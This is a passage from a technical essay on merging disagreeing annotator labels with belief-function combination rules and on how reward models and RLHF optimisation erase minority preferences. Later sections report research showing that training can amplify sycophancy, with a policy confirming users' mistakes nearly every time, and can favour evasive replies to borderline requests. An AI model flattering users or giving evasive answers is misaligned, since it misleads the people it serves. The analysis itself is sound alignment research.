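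Martin's own measure multiplies the distance by 1 minus a degree of inclusion, and it has a serious problem with comparisons between two responses. In the looser of his two definitions, one opinion is included in another if each of its sets lies inside at least one set of the other. Both members of the split panel leave 0.1 on Ω, which contains every set, so each opinion is included in the other and their conflict is zero. The stricter definition requires each set to lie inside every set of the other opinion. Half of the pairs of sets meet this condition, so the split panel's conflict is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But under this definition, a torn opinion is not included in itself, so the axioms about inclusion and identical opinions contradict each other. Daniel also criticises the inclusion axiom as ad hoc and too strong.

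The table compares the measures on the three panels and on an annotator who puts 0.9 on A and has an ignorant colleague.

| Measure | Torn | Split | Uninformed | Firm and ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.405 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong conflict | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Jousselme's distance | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Liu's pair | 0.405 and 0 | 0.81 and 0.9 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.45 |
| Martin, strict inclusion | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
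| Smallest possible κ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Daniel's plausibility conflict | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the single numbers either fails to separate torn from uninformed annotators or indicates conflict between identical opinions. A developer who wants to tell all three panels apart therefore needs both the ignorance mass and a conflict measure.

With three or more responses to compare, a κ of zero no longer guarantees agreement. In an example from Destercke and Burger, one source puts 0.6 on "A or B" and 0.4 on "A or C", while the other puts 0.5 on "B or C" and 0.5 on Ω. Every set in one opinion overlaps every set in the other, so κ is 0, even though A is entirely plausible under the first opinion and the second contains evidence against it. Daniel and Kratochvíl (2021) call such cases hidden conflicts in *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions*. Pichon and colleagues expose them by combining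 the merged opinion with itself, which gives a conflict of 0.36 here.

### A rule that keeps the conflict as an alarm

Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination*, build a distance into the combination itself. Their rule, Combination With Adapted Conflict (CWAC), is a weighted average of the unnormalised rule and Dempster's rule:

m(S) = D × m∩(S) + (1 − D) × m⊕(S),

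where m⊕ is the result of Dempster's rule and D is the largest distance between any two of the sources. Since Dempster's rule leaves nothing on the empty set, the remaining conflict is D × κ. Similar opinions have a D near 0, and the rule then behaves like Dempster's. When two sources are certain of different answers, D is 1 and all the conflict remains.

For the torn panel, D is 0 and the conflict disappears. D is also 0 for the uninformed panel, and it is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for the split panel. The ignorance mass remains 1 for the uninformed panel but is 0.017 for the torn panel, so the output distinguishes all three.

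Lefèvre and Elouedi tested the rule on invented opinions about three possible answers. Five similar sources each put between 0.50 and 0.60 on the first answer and most of the rest on the third. Although the sources broadly agreed, the unnormalised rule gave a conflict of 0.93, while CWAC gave 0.11. They then added a sixth source that put 0.5 on the second answer and nothing on any set containing the first. The unnormalised conflict rose only to 0.99, while CWAC's rose to 0.56. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged conflict both times under the unnormalised rule, but only after the sixth source was added under CWAC.

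With six sources, the third answer receives more than 99% of the mass outside the empty set, though none of the six considered it the most likely. Zadeh's problem recurs here because the sixth source ruled out the first answer and the other five gave the second answer very little support.

CWAC can't avoid such results, because its masses on non-empty sets are Dempster's masses multiplied by 1 − Dκ. For Zadeh's doctors, it assigns 0.99 to conflict and the rest to the tumour, so the betting odds are the same as under the unnormalised rule. The useful part of CWAC is Dκ, which a developer could store beside a different result, such as the average of the opinions.

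Total ignorance is neutral when CWAC combines two opinions, as Lefèvre and Elouedi say, but it can add conflict when there are more. If a totally ignorant annotator joins the torn panel, the largest distance rises from 0 to 0.45 and the conflict becomes 0.45 × 0.405 = 0.18, although that annotator has contradicted nobody. Like Yager's rule and the PCR rules, CWAC also isn't associative.

A more important limit is that the largest distance is the same whether one annotator dissents or half the panel does. In another experiment, Lefèvre and Elouedi divided 20 sources between two groups with different opinions. CWAC's conflict jumped to its maximum as soon as one source from the second group joined, then stayed level as the proportions changed. They mention that the average distance could be used instead. The next table compares the largest and average distances for panels of 50, in which each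 voter puts 0.9 on the chosen response.

| Panel | κ | CWAC, largest distance | CWAC, average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 torn | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 49:1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 40:10 | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 25:25 | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The largest distance detects a lone dissenter but is almost as high for her as for an even split. The average distance grows with the size of the minority, so it barely registers a single dissenter. It is simpler to report the largest distance as the conflict score and put the vote shares beside it, which shows both how strong the disagreement is and how many people dissent. A developer who sees "conflict 0.81, votes 49:1" would know to look at one annotator's reasons, whereas "conflict 0.90, votes 25:25" indicates a divided population.

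### Discounting the sources that disagree

Many researchers use conflict measures for a different purpose, which is to reduce the conflict before combining anything. If a developer has no record of how reliable the sources are, Martin suggests estimating it from how much each source conflicts with the rest:

α = (1 − Conf^λ)^(1/λ).

Here Conf is the source's average distance from the other sources, α is the share of its mass that remains after discounting, and λ is a positive number that controls how heavily the formula discounts the source. Klein and Colot (2011) report in *Singular sources mining using evidential conflict analysis* that the method's inventors chose a λ of 1.5.

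In an example panel of five, four annotators put 0.9 on A, one puts 0.9 on B, and all leave 0.1 on Ω. The dissenter is at a distance of 0.9 from everyone else. Each of the others is at a distance of 0 from three people and 0.9 from the dissenter, an average of 0.225. The formula gives the dissenter an α of 0.28 and the others 0.93. After discounting, the dissenter has only 0.25 on B and 0.75 on Ω, while each of the others still has 0.83 on A.

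| | Before discounting | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Average mass on A | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Average mass on B | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Average mass on Ω | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| κ for the whole panel | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The ratio of support for A to support for B rises from 4:1 to about 13:1, and most of the conflict disappears. The formula has turned the dissenter's firm opinion into apparent ignorance because she was outnumbered, without any new information about her.

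In the split panel, the two members are a distance of 0.9 apart, so each keeps only 28% of their mass. Dempster's rule then gives 0.20 to A, 0.20 to B and 0.60 to Ω, which makes two people with firm, opposite opinions look as if they know little.

The formula can penalise an annotator even when nobody contradicts her. If she puts a mass of 0.9 on A and her four colleagues express complete ignorance, her distance from them is 0.64 and the discount reduces her mass on A to 0.56. A measure that treated ignorance as compatible with every opinion would leave hers unchanged.

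Other measures of dissent behave differently as panels grow. Johan Schubert's degree of falsity calculates how much κ falls when a source leaves:

falsity = (κ − κ without the source) / (1 − κ without the source).

In the 4:1 panel, this is 0.90 for the dissenter and 0.008 for each of the others. In a 3:2 panel, it is 0.89 for each member of the minority and 0.45 for each member of the majority, so having an ally barely lowers a dissenter's value. Klein and Colot criticise this dependence on panel size and note that the formula fails in large panels where κ is too close to 1 for a computer to distinguish it from 1.

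For most panels, their own criterion is close to a source's average κ with the other sources. When everyone is equally firm, it depends only on the proportions of the vote, so dissenters score 0.65 in both a 4:1 and a 40:10 panel. But like κ, it doesn't distinguish annotators who are torn from annotators who disagree with each other. In a panel of 50, everyone scores about 0.4 whether the votes divide evenly or all 50 people are torn.

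*Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (Zhou, Martin and Pan, 2017) presents another form of discounting by dissent. Its rule for large groups, LNS, discounts each side by its share of the votes. This leaves conflicts of 0.02, 0.16 and 0.25 for the 49:1, 40:10 and 25:25 panels, so the conflict follows the vote shares, unlike κ and CWAC's largest distance. However, LNS groups evidence by the answer it supports and doesn't record who supplied it. One annotator with a reason for each response contributes to both groups, much as two opposed annotators would.

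Zhou and colleagues illustrate the rule with six sources. One puts 0.9 on the second of three answers, and the other five each put between 0.1 and 0.3 on the first. Dempster's rule gives the second answer 0.77, and averaging gives each of these answers 0.15. LNS gives the first answer 0.45 and the second 0.07, with 0.40 on Ω and 0.08 on the empty set. Zhou and colleagues consider the LNS result correct because it reflects the majority opinion and they regard the lone source as unreliable. But the five majority sources each left between 0.7 and 0.9 on Ω, so the same numbers could describe one specialist and five people with weak opinions.

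### When the dissenter is right

Klein and Colot note that a source may disagree with all the others because it is faulty or because it detected something they missed. Lefèvre and Elouedi describe a case where an obstacle blocks several sensors' view of a target, while one sensor in a different position has a clear view. Discounting each reading by its distance from the others would suppress the only useful one.

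Suppose four annotators on a preference panel prefer medical answer A because it is clearly written, and a pharmacist prefers B because A recommends a dangerous dose. Before the votes, each answer is equally likely to be the medically correct one. If each of the four is right 60% of the time, independently, their votes give odds of (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about five to one, for A. If the pharmacist is right 95% of the time, her vote gives odds of 19 to one for B. Together, the five votes give B a 79% probability of being correct. A developer needs to know how accurate the annotators are to calculate this, and measuring how far apart their judgments are doesn't provide that information.

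The case for the dissenter is stronger if the majority's errors have a common cause. Zhou and colleagues concede that LNS fails when the same interference makes two sensors of one type malfunction while a third, of a different type, works properly. They suggest combining the two similar sensors first, then combining the result with the third. A developer could likewise group annotators who share a background or rely on the same argument, but a table of votes doesn't show which annotators do.

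To help find out whether a dissenting annotator is informed, a developer can give her items with known answers, repeat some questions, and have someone else check any error she points out. If she does badly on these tests, the developer has a reason to discount her judgments other than that she is outnumbered. Reward models that learn how much to trust each annotator need a similar safeguard if they judge reliability by agreement with the majority.

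When people disagree about taste, the dissenter needs no special knowledge to be right about what she prefers, and discounting her makes the record less accurate. Lefèvre and Elouedi meant their alarm to prompt a choice between giving the unusual source more weight and treating it as an error. When the question is one of taste, a developer could do neither and keep the 4:1 vote as it is.

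## Whether rules for combining evidence suit human preferences

A combination rule merges reports about one question, such as which illness a patient has. Whether it suits preference labels depends on what the labels report. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each of several common rules gives the correct probability. Suppose one source gives a statement a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8. If each figure applies under a different reading of the statement, and both readings are equally likely, the average of 0.55 is correct. If the sources started from even odds and have independent evidence about the same reading, multiplying their odds gives the correct probability, 0.63.

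Tammet and colleagues prove that these two rules always favour the same side. A developer who checks only which response wins under the merged labels would therefore never notice having chosen the wrong rule. The reward model would still learn different rewards, because the Bradley–Terry model converts 0.55 into a reward difference of 0.20 and 0.63 into a difference of 0.54.

### Four assumptions

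Dempster's rule assumes that the question has one true answer. That assumption holds when annotators check whether a response gives the wrong date for a treaty. If two of them have independent evidence and each gives a probability of 0.8 that the date is wrong, it is correct to multiply the odds, which raises the probability to 0.94. The assumption fails when annotators compare the tone of two condolence messages, because one can prefer the warmer message and the other the more restrained one without either being mistaken. In the probability model that Tammet and colleagues give for Dempster's rule, dividing by 1 − κ means throwing out every case in which two opposing sources both have decisive evidence. Such cases can't occur with the treaty date, but with the condolence messages they are the cases in which two people firmly prefer different messages, and a developer would want to record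 that disagreement.

The rule also needs a frame that is complete and means the same to everyone. "Does this code run?" meets both conditions, but comparisons involving refusals often meet neither. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door, response A refuses and response B gives full instructions. One annotator picks the safer response and another picks the more helpful one, so they are answering different questions. A third would have preferred a reply that asks whose door it is, but the frame {A, B} doesn't include that option. Averaging works better when annotators interpret the question differently, but the developer has to know how common each interpretation is.

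Independence holds when one annotator checks a quotation against the book and another checks it against a recording of the author. It fails when annotators judge whether an answer about immigration is fair and all rely on the same newspaper, or on the same line in the developer's guidelines. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this kind of dependence among language models that act as judges. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for correlated sources,

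effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation),

then gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges, which matches their estimate. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. If all ten agreed and each vote carried a mass of 0.6, Dempster's rule would leave an ignorance mass of 0.0001, whereas 3.5 independent votes would leave about 0.04.

The last assumption is that the developer knows how reliable each source is. *Measuring the expertise of workers for crowdsourcing applications* (Dubois, Gros and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which reliability could be measured. Workers rated the sound quality of short pieces of music. Five of the twelve pieces in each batch contained a known amount of noise, so the researchers knew what scores those five should get. They measured a worker's expertise by how closely her scores and ranking of the five matched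 the expected ones.

Scoring annotators against an answer key can still mismeasure their expertise. *Estimation of the qualification and behavior of a contributor* (Thierry, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method rated American workers as more expert than Asian ones, and that Dubois and colleagues attributed the gap to cultural differences. If people in different places use a five-point scale differently, giving less weight to low scorers would partly penalize them for their culture. No answer key exists for contested values, such as whether a chatbot should joke about religion. If a developer wrote one, the scores would measure how closely each annotator's values match the developer's.

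### Votes or evidence?

These failures support the view that combining preferences requires a theory of voting. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) divide reward learning into two problems: extending judgments to responses that nobody has rated, and merging the judgments of people who disagree. They argue that research has dealt almost entirely with the first. For the second, they turn to social choice theory, which studies voting rules. Because an election has no hidden correct winner, the theory judges these rules by principles, such as that a unanimous preference should stand. From this point of view, Dempster's rule is fundamentally mistaken in treating a minority's taste as a probable error.

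Voting theory doesn't fully apply to annotator preferences either. Dai and Fleisig point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, and that the theory often assumes every voter ranks them all. An annotator sees a small sample from an unlimited set of responses, and the reward model has to score responses that no annotator saw.

A more serious difficulty is that many labels mix fact and value. Errors played a part in up to a quarter of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues categorised, and many disputes fell into more than one category. An annotator may reject a medical answer both because it is long and because it recommends a dangerous dose. Counting votes treats both reasons as preferences, even though people who voted for the answer might change their minds if they knew the dose was dangerous.

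A developer could handle the two parts separately, using a rule for independent evidence to estimate the fact and a count of votes to measure the taste. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer answer A if its dose were safe, and none would if it were dangerous. Two pharmacists check the dose independently, starting from even odds, and each puts the probability that it is dangerous at 0.8. Each judgment gives odds of 4 to 1 that the dose is dangerous, so together they give 16 to 1, which leaves about a 6% chance that it is safe. The expected share of informed annotators who prefer A is 0.06 × 0.6, or about 4%. This works only if the developer asks about the dose separately, because a vote for B doesn't show whether the annotator was judging the dose or expressing a taste.

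Each person's preferences are also a fact to discover. Dai and Fleisig consider annotators whose recorded choices give some features, such as length, more weight than the annotators really place on them. If one such annotator answers the same question several times, her answers are imperfect evidence of a single preference, and a rule for combining evidence can suit them if it allows for her remembering earlier answers. Merging the results across people is a different operation, and for questions of taste it should preserve the share of people who hold each preference.

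The hardest cases arise when people disagree about whether a question is factual. Whether an answer is harmful, for example, depends on the empirical question of how likely someone is to misuse it and on a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A developer who treats the whole question as factual would let the majority's tolerance for risk overrule everyone else's.

### Turning a vote into masses

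Before applying any of these rules, a developer has to convert each label into a mass function. Thierry, Hoarau and colleagues (2022), in *Real bird dataset with imprecise and uncertain values*, did this with answers from people who identified birds in photographs and rated their certainty from 1 ("totally uncertain") to 7 ("totally certain"). For a certainty of c,

m(chosen answer) = (c − 1) / 6, and m(Ω) = 1 − m(chosen answer).

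A person who is "rather certain" (5) therefore puts 0.67 on her answer, and one who is "neutral" (4) puts 0.5 on it. The data don't require the seven steps to be equally spaced. The top of the scale causes the most trouble, because a mass of 1 rules out any error. In one campaign with ten possible birds, people who chose a single name and called themselves totally certain were right 91% of the time. A mass of 0.9 would match that accuracy, since it gives a betting probability of 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91. If two such people disagree and each has a mass of 1, κ is 1 and Dempster's rule is undefined.

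When someone revises an answer, the researchers divide her belief between the old answer and the new one, using two weights that add up to 1. They let the user choose the weights. Suppose she is "certain" (6) that a bird is a carrion crow or a rook, then narrows this to a carrion crow but is only "neutral". Equal weights put 0.42 on the pair, 0.25 on the carrion crow and 0.33 on Ω. Weights of 0.8 for the old answer and 0.2 for the new one put 0.67 on the pair, 0.10 on the carrion crow and 0.23 on Ω.

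Most preference votes don't include a level of certainty, so the developer has to choose a mass for each vote. The table shows how this choice affects a 3:2 vote.

| Mass per vote | m(A), Dempster | m(B), Dempster | κ | BetP(A), Dempster | BetP(A), average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

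The same five votes can produce a mild lean or near-certainty, depending on the mass assigned to each vote. Averaging produces much less variation, but it understates the majority's 60% share unless each vote has a mass of 1.

Items with known answers narrow the choice of how much mass to give an annotator's vote, but they don't fully determine it. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time on questions with two answers. If she knows the answer 60% of the time and guesses otherwise, the natural mass is 0.6, because 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. But in ordinary probability, a vote with 80% accuracy multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Under Dempster's rule, a mass of 0.6 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' plausibilities by only 1/0.4 = 2.5, and it takes a mass of 0.75 to reach 4. Questions of taste have no known answers, so the developer has no measured accuracy to start from.

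Some conversions destroy a distinction before any rule can preserve it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment with Explicit Uncertainty*, built a system called UMAR to predict whether a company will have to correct its published accounts. Each of its components gives a probability p of high risk, and the ignorance mass is the entropy of that probability, which runs from 0 at certainty to 1 at p = 0.5:

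m(Ω) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The remaining mass goes to high and low risk in the ratio p to 1 − p. A torn annotator with a p of 0.5 would get an ignorance mass of 1, the same as an uninformed one. Any method that starts from probabilities has this problem.

### Why votes alone can't separate torn from split panels

With only one vote per person and no record of who cast it, a developer can't tell whether individual annotators are undecided or disagree with each other. The following argument assumes that the developer draws a new annotator at random from a large population for every vote.

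1. Let q be the chance that a particular annotator picks A. In a torn population, everyone has a q of 0.5. In a split population, half the people have a q of 1 and the other half a q of 0.
2. In the torn population, the next vote is for A with probability 0.5. In the split population, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, which is also 0.5.
3. Each vote comes from a new person, so the votes are independent. Any particular sequence of n votes has a probability of 0.5ⁿ in both populations.
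4. The same holds for every pair of responses, so any possible dataset is equally likely under either population.
5. Any reward model or combination rule that uses only this dataset will therefore produce the same results, with the same probabilities, in both cases.

With four votes per pair, for example, both populations give a 2:2 split 37.5% of the time and a unanimous vote 12.5% of the time. An evenly and firmly divided population would therefore appear to agree completely on one pair in eight.

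The argument covers uneven splits too, since the data depend only on the average value of q.

A fixed panel is an exception. If the same two people with opposite tastes judge every pair, they will always split 1:1, whereas two torn people would agree about half the time. But to use this pattern, the developer has to know that the same people judged every pair, which is already information about identity.

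The next table lists what a developer could collect in addition and how members of each panel would typically respond.

| Information collected | Torn | Split | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | A or B, evenly | A or B, evenly | A or B, evenly |
| A second vote on the same pair | Matches the first half the time | Always matches | Matches half the time |
| The same person's votes on similar pairs | No pattern | A consistent pattern | No pattern |
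| Stated confidence | Low | High | Low |
| Options for "either" and "cannot say" | "Either" | A or B | "Cannot say" |

A second vote from each person helps because it shows how much q varies between people. On average, a quarter of torn people vote for A both times, compared with half of the people in the split population.

Knowing who made each judgment allows a similar test without asking anyone the same question twice. If people disagree about length, someone who prefers the shorter answer to one question will tend to prefer the shorter answer to the next. The test fails when an opinion affects only one pair of answers.

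Only the extra options distinguish all three panels, and the developer has to define them carefully. In the bird campaigns, choosing two names means "it is one of these, and I don't know which", because only one can be right. But an annotator who answers "either" to a preference question may know that she likes both responses equally. Her vote should count as a third answer, "tie", while a vote of "cannot say" should go to Ω.

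### What crowdsourcing experiments found

Four of the six bird photograph campaigns offered such an option by letting contributors select several names, and 45% to 58% of the answers contained more than one. A form that accepted only one name would have recorded all of these as definite choices. In a campaign that let people revise their answers, they widened a single name to several in 88 of 461 opportunities and narrowed a longer list in 352 of 1,066.

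Thierry, Martin and colleagues used five of these campaigns to test MONITOR, a method that estimates how far to trust each contributor. It assigns her a profile (expert, good, average or bad) based on how many names she selects, how certain she says she is, how long she takes and whether she can repeat her previous answer when asked. It then discounts her masses according to that profile and averages them with everyone else's.

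In the two campaigns where the five possible names changed with every photograph, belief functions identified more birds correctly than majority voting did, and MONITOR's individual discounts did slightly better than a uniform 10% discount. In the three campaigns with a fixed list of ten birds, no method was consistently best. The researchers also compared MONITOR with expectation-maximization (EM), which estimates the true answers and each contributor's accuracy together.

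| Ten-bird campaign | Best results | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|
| One name only | MONITOR and EM | Majority vote and plain average of masses |
| Several names allowed | Plain average of masses | MONITOR and EM |
| Several names, with revision | MONITOR and EM | Majority vote |

The profiles were often wrong. MONITOR put 31% to 54% of contributors in the correct one of the four groups. EM put just over 60% in the correct group in the two campaigns where both methods could run. MONITOR is meant to work without an answer key, but the researchers used the true bird names in half of the data to tune its weights and discounts.

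They also compared ways of combining the masses. The plain average did best in every campaign that allowed several names. Of the two single-name campaigns, the multiplying rule did best in one and LNS, the rule for large groups, did best in the other. Multiplication did poorly even though the task should favour it, since every photograph has one correct answer and the contributors didn't consult each other. The most likely reason is that similar species mislead many people in the same way, so their errors aren't independent.

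Applying MONITOR to contested values would be risky. It treats contributors as experts when they are quick, certain, precise and attentive, and someone with a rigid opinion also fits that description. A thoughtful annotator who hesitates between two responses would look average, and the tuned discounts left average contributors with only 20% to 50% of their mass.

### Panels of language-model judges

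Developers increasingly combine judgments from language models too, and several recent systems use Dempster's rule to do so. UMAR is unusual because it reports the conflict. Its three components are trained classifiers rather than chat models, and they assess a company's written report, its financial ratios and the issues its auditors raised. The system calculates the conflict, κ, between each pair of components and sends the case to a person if the highest value exceeds 0.3.

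The alarm depends heavily on how UMAR calculates its masses. If one component gives a 95% risk and another gives 5%, κ is 0.46 and the case goes to a person. At 90% and 10%, the entropy formula moves so much mass to Ω that κ falls to 0.23, and the case isn't reviewed even though the components clearly contradict each other.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, replacing Dempster's rule with a simple average lowered the system's ability to rank companies by risk from 0.782 to 0.758 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The test set had 640 cases, probably including only about 50 corrections, so this is modest evidence for the rule. The outcome is also a fact that people can check later, unlike most preferences.

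Other systems calculate the conflict term κ but use it only for normalization. In *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026), several language models debate a problem, and Dempster's rule merges masses that represent which other models each one should consult. The result controls how much randomness a model uses in its next answer. *EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines three signals from inside a single model to estimate confidence in a ranking. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tests the rule on scores for individual facts in a case, then decides by betting odds after normalization.

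Some applications of Dempster's rule also fit its independence assumption poorly. *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (2025) uses the rule to merge one model's varied answers to questions about a claim, then takes a majority vote among the verdicts of three merging methods. Repeated answers from one model share its knowledge and mistakes. JailJudge, a 2024 system that *CourtGuard* (2026) uses as a baseline, asks three instances of a judge whether a response shows that a user has bypassed a model's safety rules, then uses Dempster's rule to produce one consensus verdict.

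Letting judges report conflict doesn't help if those reports are lost when the verdicts are combined. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three language models assessed claims with mixed evidence and could answer "conflicting". The panels wrongly took a side in 27 cases. All three judges took that side in 14 of them, but in the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. A panel could instead report a conflict whenever any judge does, but it would then settle fewer claims.

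Evaluation data can also hide the problem. In *Count Evidence, Not Sentences*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a different rule, adding up log-odds from a language model's judgment of each sentence to infer the values expressed in social media posts. This rule beat the best of three simpler methods by an average of 4.5 percentage points. But the human labels required agreement between at least two of three annotators, and the researchers discarded posts without a stable majority. The result therefore doesn't show how the rule would handle posts that readers disagree about.

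Nobody appears to have trained a language model's reward model on preference labels merged with Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule, PCR or any of the other alternatives to Dempster's rule. The nearest precedent is a 2018 crowdsourcing method by Abassi and Boukhris, described by Thierry and colleagues. It discounts contributors according to their accuracy, merges their answers with CWAC (the rule designed to preserve conflict as a warning) and then picks an answer by betting odds. The method was more accurate than majority voting, but calculating the betting odds divides out the conflict that CWAC had kept. Predictions about how these rules would change a policy's behaviour therefore rest on calculations like those in the tables above rather than on experiments.

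## What a standard reward model does with disagreement

Most developers combine annotators' votes more simply than any of these combination rules do. They either take the majority label for each pair or pool the labels, treating every vote as a separate training example. They then fit a Bradley–Terry reward model and train the policy against it. Information about disagreement can be lost at any of these steps.

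### Majority labels and pooled labels

Suppose three of five annotators prefer a short answer A and two prefer a long answer B. With majority labels, the dataset contains a single example in which A won. A 5:0 vote would produce the same example, so the disagreement is lost before training starts. The loss on this example is 0.51 at a reward gap of 0.405 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and keeps falling as the gap grows.

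When the labels are pooled, A wins three examples and B wins two, so the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, the same as for any panel that splits 60:40. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking this gap.

A smaller gap between two responses' rewards doesn't show why people disagreed. Over many similar pairs, the torn, split and uninformed panels all divide their votes evenly, so each panel gets a gap of 0 and a firm dispute looks the same as indifference.

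Majority labels have another problem, which gets worse as panels grow. Suppose 60% of a population prefers the shorter answer on many similar pairs, and a developer draws a new panel for each pair.

| Annotators per pair | Pairs whose majority prefers the shorter answer | Gap with majority labels | Gap with pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 | 0.405 |
| 51 | 93% | 2.5 | 0.405 |

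A developer who pays for more annotators per pair therefore gets a less accurate record of how many people prefer each answer. As with Dempster's rule, this would help if the minority were wrong about a fact.

Some developers also remove disputed pairs, as the original release of HelpSteer2 did. Suppose two annotators judge each pair independently, with chances p₁ and p₂ of choosing A, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. The remaining pairs favour A over B in the ratio

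p₁p₂ : (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Deleting the pairs on which two annotators disagree is equivalent to combining their judgments by Dempster's rule with no ignorance mass, and the fraction deleted is the conflict mass κ. If each annotator independently chooses A over B 60% of the time, A wins 69% of the remaining pairs, and the reward gap between A and B doubles from 0.41 to 0.81.

### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

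Even when the reward model records a 60:40 division accurately, the policy step can remove it. With a penalty weight of β on moving away from the starting policy, the best possible policy has a known form:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β).

If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the new odds for A are e^(gap/β). For a 60:40 vote, these odds are 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one, so the policy gives the majority's response about 98% of the time.

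| Penalty weight β | Outputs with A after a 51:49 vote | Outputs with A after a 60:40 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | almost 100% |

Here the apparent consensus arises during optimisation, after the reward model has fitted the labels correctly. The odds of 58 to one match the odds that the car was red after 30 of 50 witnesses said so. Dividing the reward by 0.1 has the same effect as combining ten independent pieces of evidence, although the 60% was the share of people who had a particular preference.

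If the policy can't tell users apart, it pleases more of them by concentrating on one answer. Always giving A pleases the 60% who prefer it, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. But anyone who looked only at the policy's outputs would conclude that almost nobody prefers B.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy matches the reward model's preferences only if β is 1 and the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. If the starting policy favours B by nine to one, A gets 14% of outputs with β = 1 and 86.5% with β = 0.1. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, minority preferences have almost no effect on the policy, even with a perfect reward model.

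Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and found that the starting policy usually gave one of two sampled responses nearly all the probability. They suspect length is the cause, because the probability of a text shrinks with every word. This imbalance probably overstates the problem for users, who care whether an answer is short and not which of many short answers they get.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. This makes each response's probability proportional to e^reward, so a 60:40 vote produces outputs in the same ratio. With β = 1, a practical version reduced the mismatch between Llama-2-7B and its reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on their measure. However, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and the text became somewhat less predictable, which usually indicates lower quality. Matching the vote is also a poor aim for factual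 questions, because a policy would give the minority's wrong answer 40% of the time.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further, by having the policy write several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this method, called best-of-N, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the drafts, so the size of the gap between their scores, the reward model's only record of disagreement, has no effect. If short and long drafts are equally common and short ones score higher, a user gets a long answer only when every draft is long. With six drafts, that happens 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6% of the time, whether annotators favoured short answers 51:49 or 99:1.

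Shapira and colleagues focus on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more common when it is overrepresented among highly rewarded responses, and they trace that reward to the annotators' preferences. If 60% of annotators preferred replies that confirm a user's mistake, then by the calculation above, a policy that started out confirming the mistake half the time would end up confirming it 98% of the time.

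These figures describe the end point of ideal training. Developers usually stop earlier, and a real policy chooses among a vast number of responses.

### An evasive reply between two firm opinions

A case like Zadeh's shows how a reward model handles a response that nobody much wants. A user makes a borderline request, and the policy can comply, refuse or give an evasive reply. One annotator gives compliance a weight of 0.99, the evasive reply 0.01 and refusal 0. The other swaps the weights for compliance and refusal. The probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

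| Comparison | First annotator | Second annotator | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive reply preferred to compliance | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
| Evasive reply preferred to refusal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Compliance preferred to refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The reward model gives compliance and refusal equal rewards, and scores the evasive reply log(0.505/0.495) = 0.02 higher. The evasive reply ranks first because each annotator prefers it to the other's favourite. Dempster's rule also chooses the evasive reply, but gives it a belief of 1.

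Because the evasive reply's reward is only slightly higher, weak optimization favors it only slightly. With β = 0.1 and three equally likely starting responses, the policy gives the evasive reply 38% of the time and each of the others 31%. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the evasive reply's share to 79%, and best-of-N sampling with ten drafts selects it 98% of the time.

As in Zadeh's example, the result depends heavily on the zeros. If each annotator gives her own favourite a weight of 0.98 and the other annotator's favourite 0.01 instead of 0, the evasive reply scores 1.07 lower than the other two. It ranks first only if each annotator would choose it over the other annotator's favourite more than about 99% of the time.

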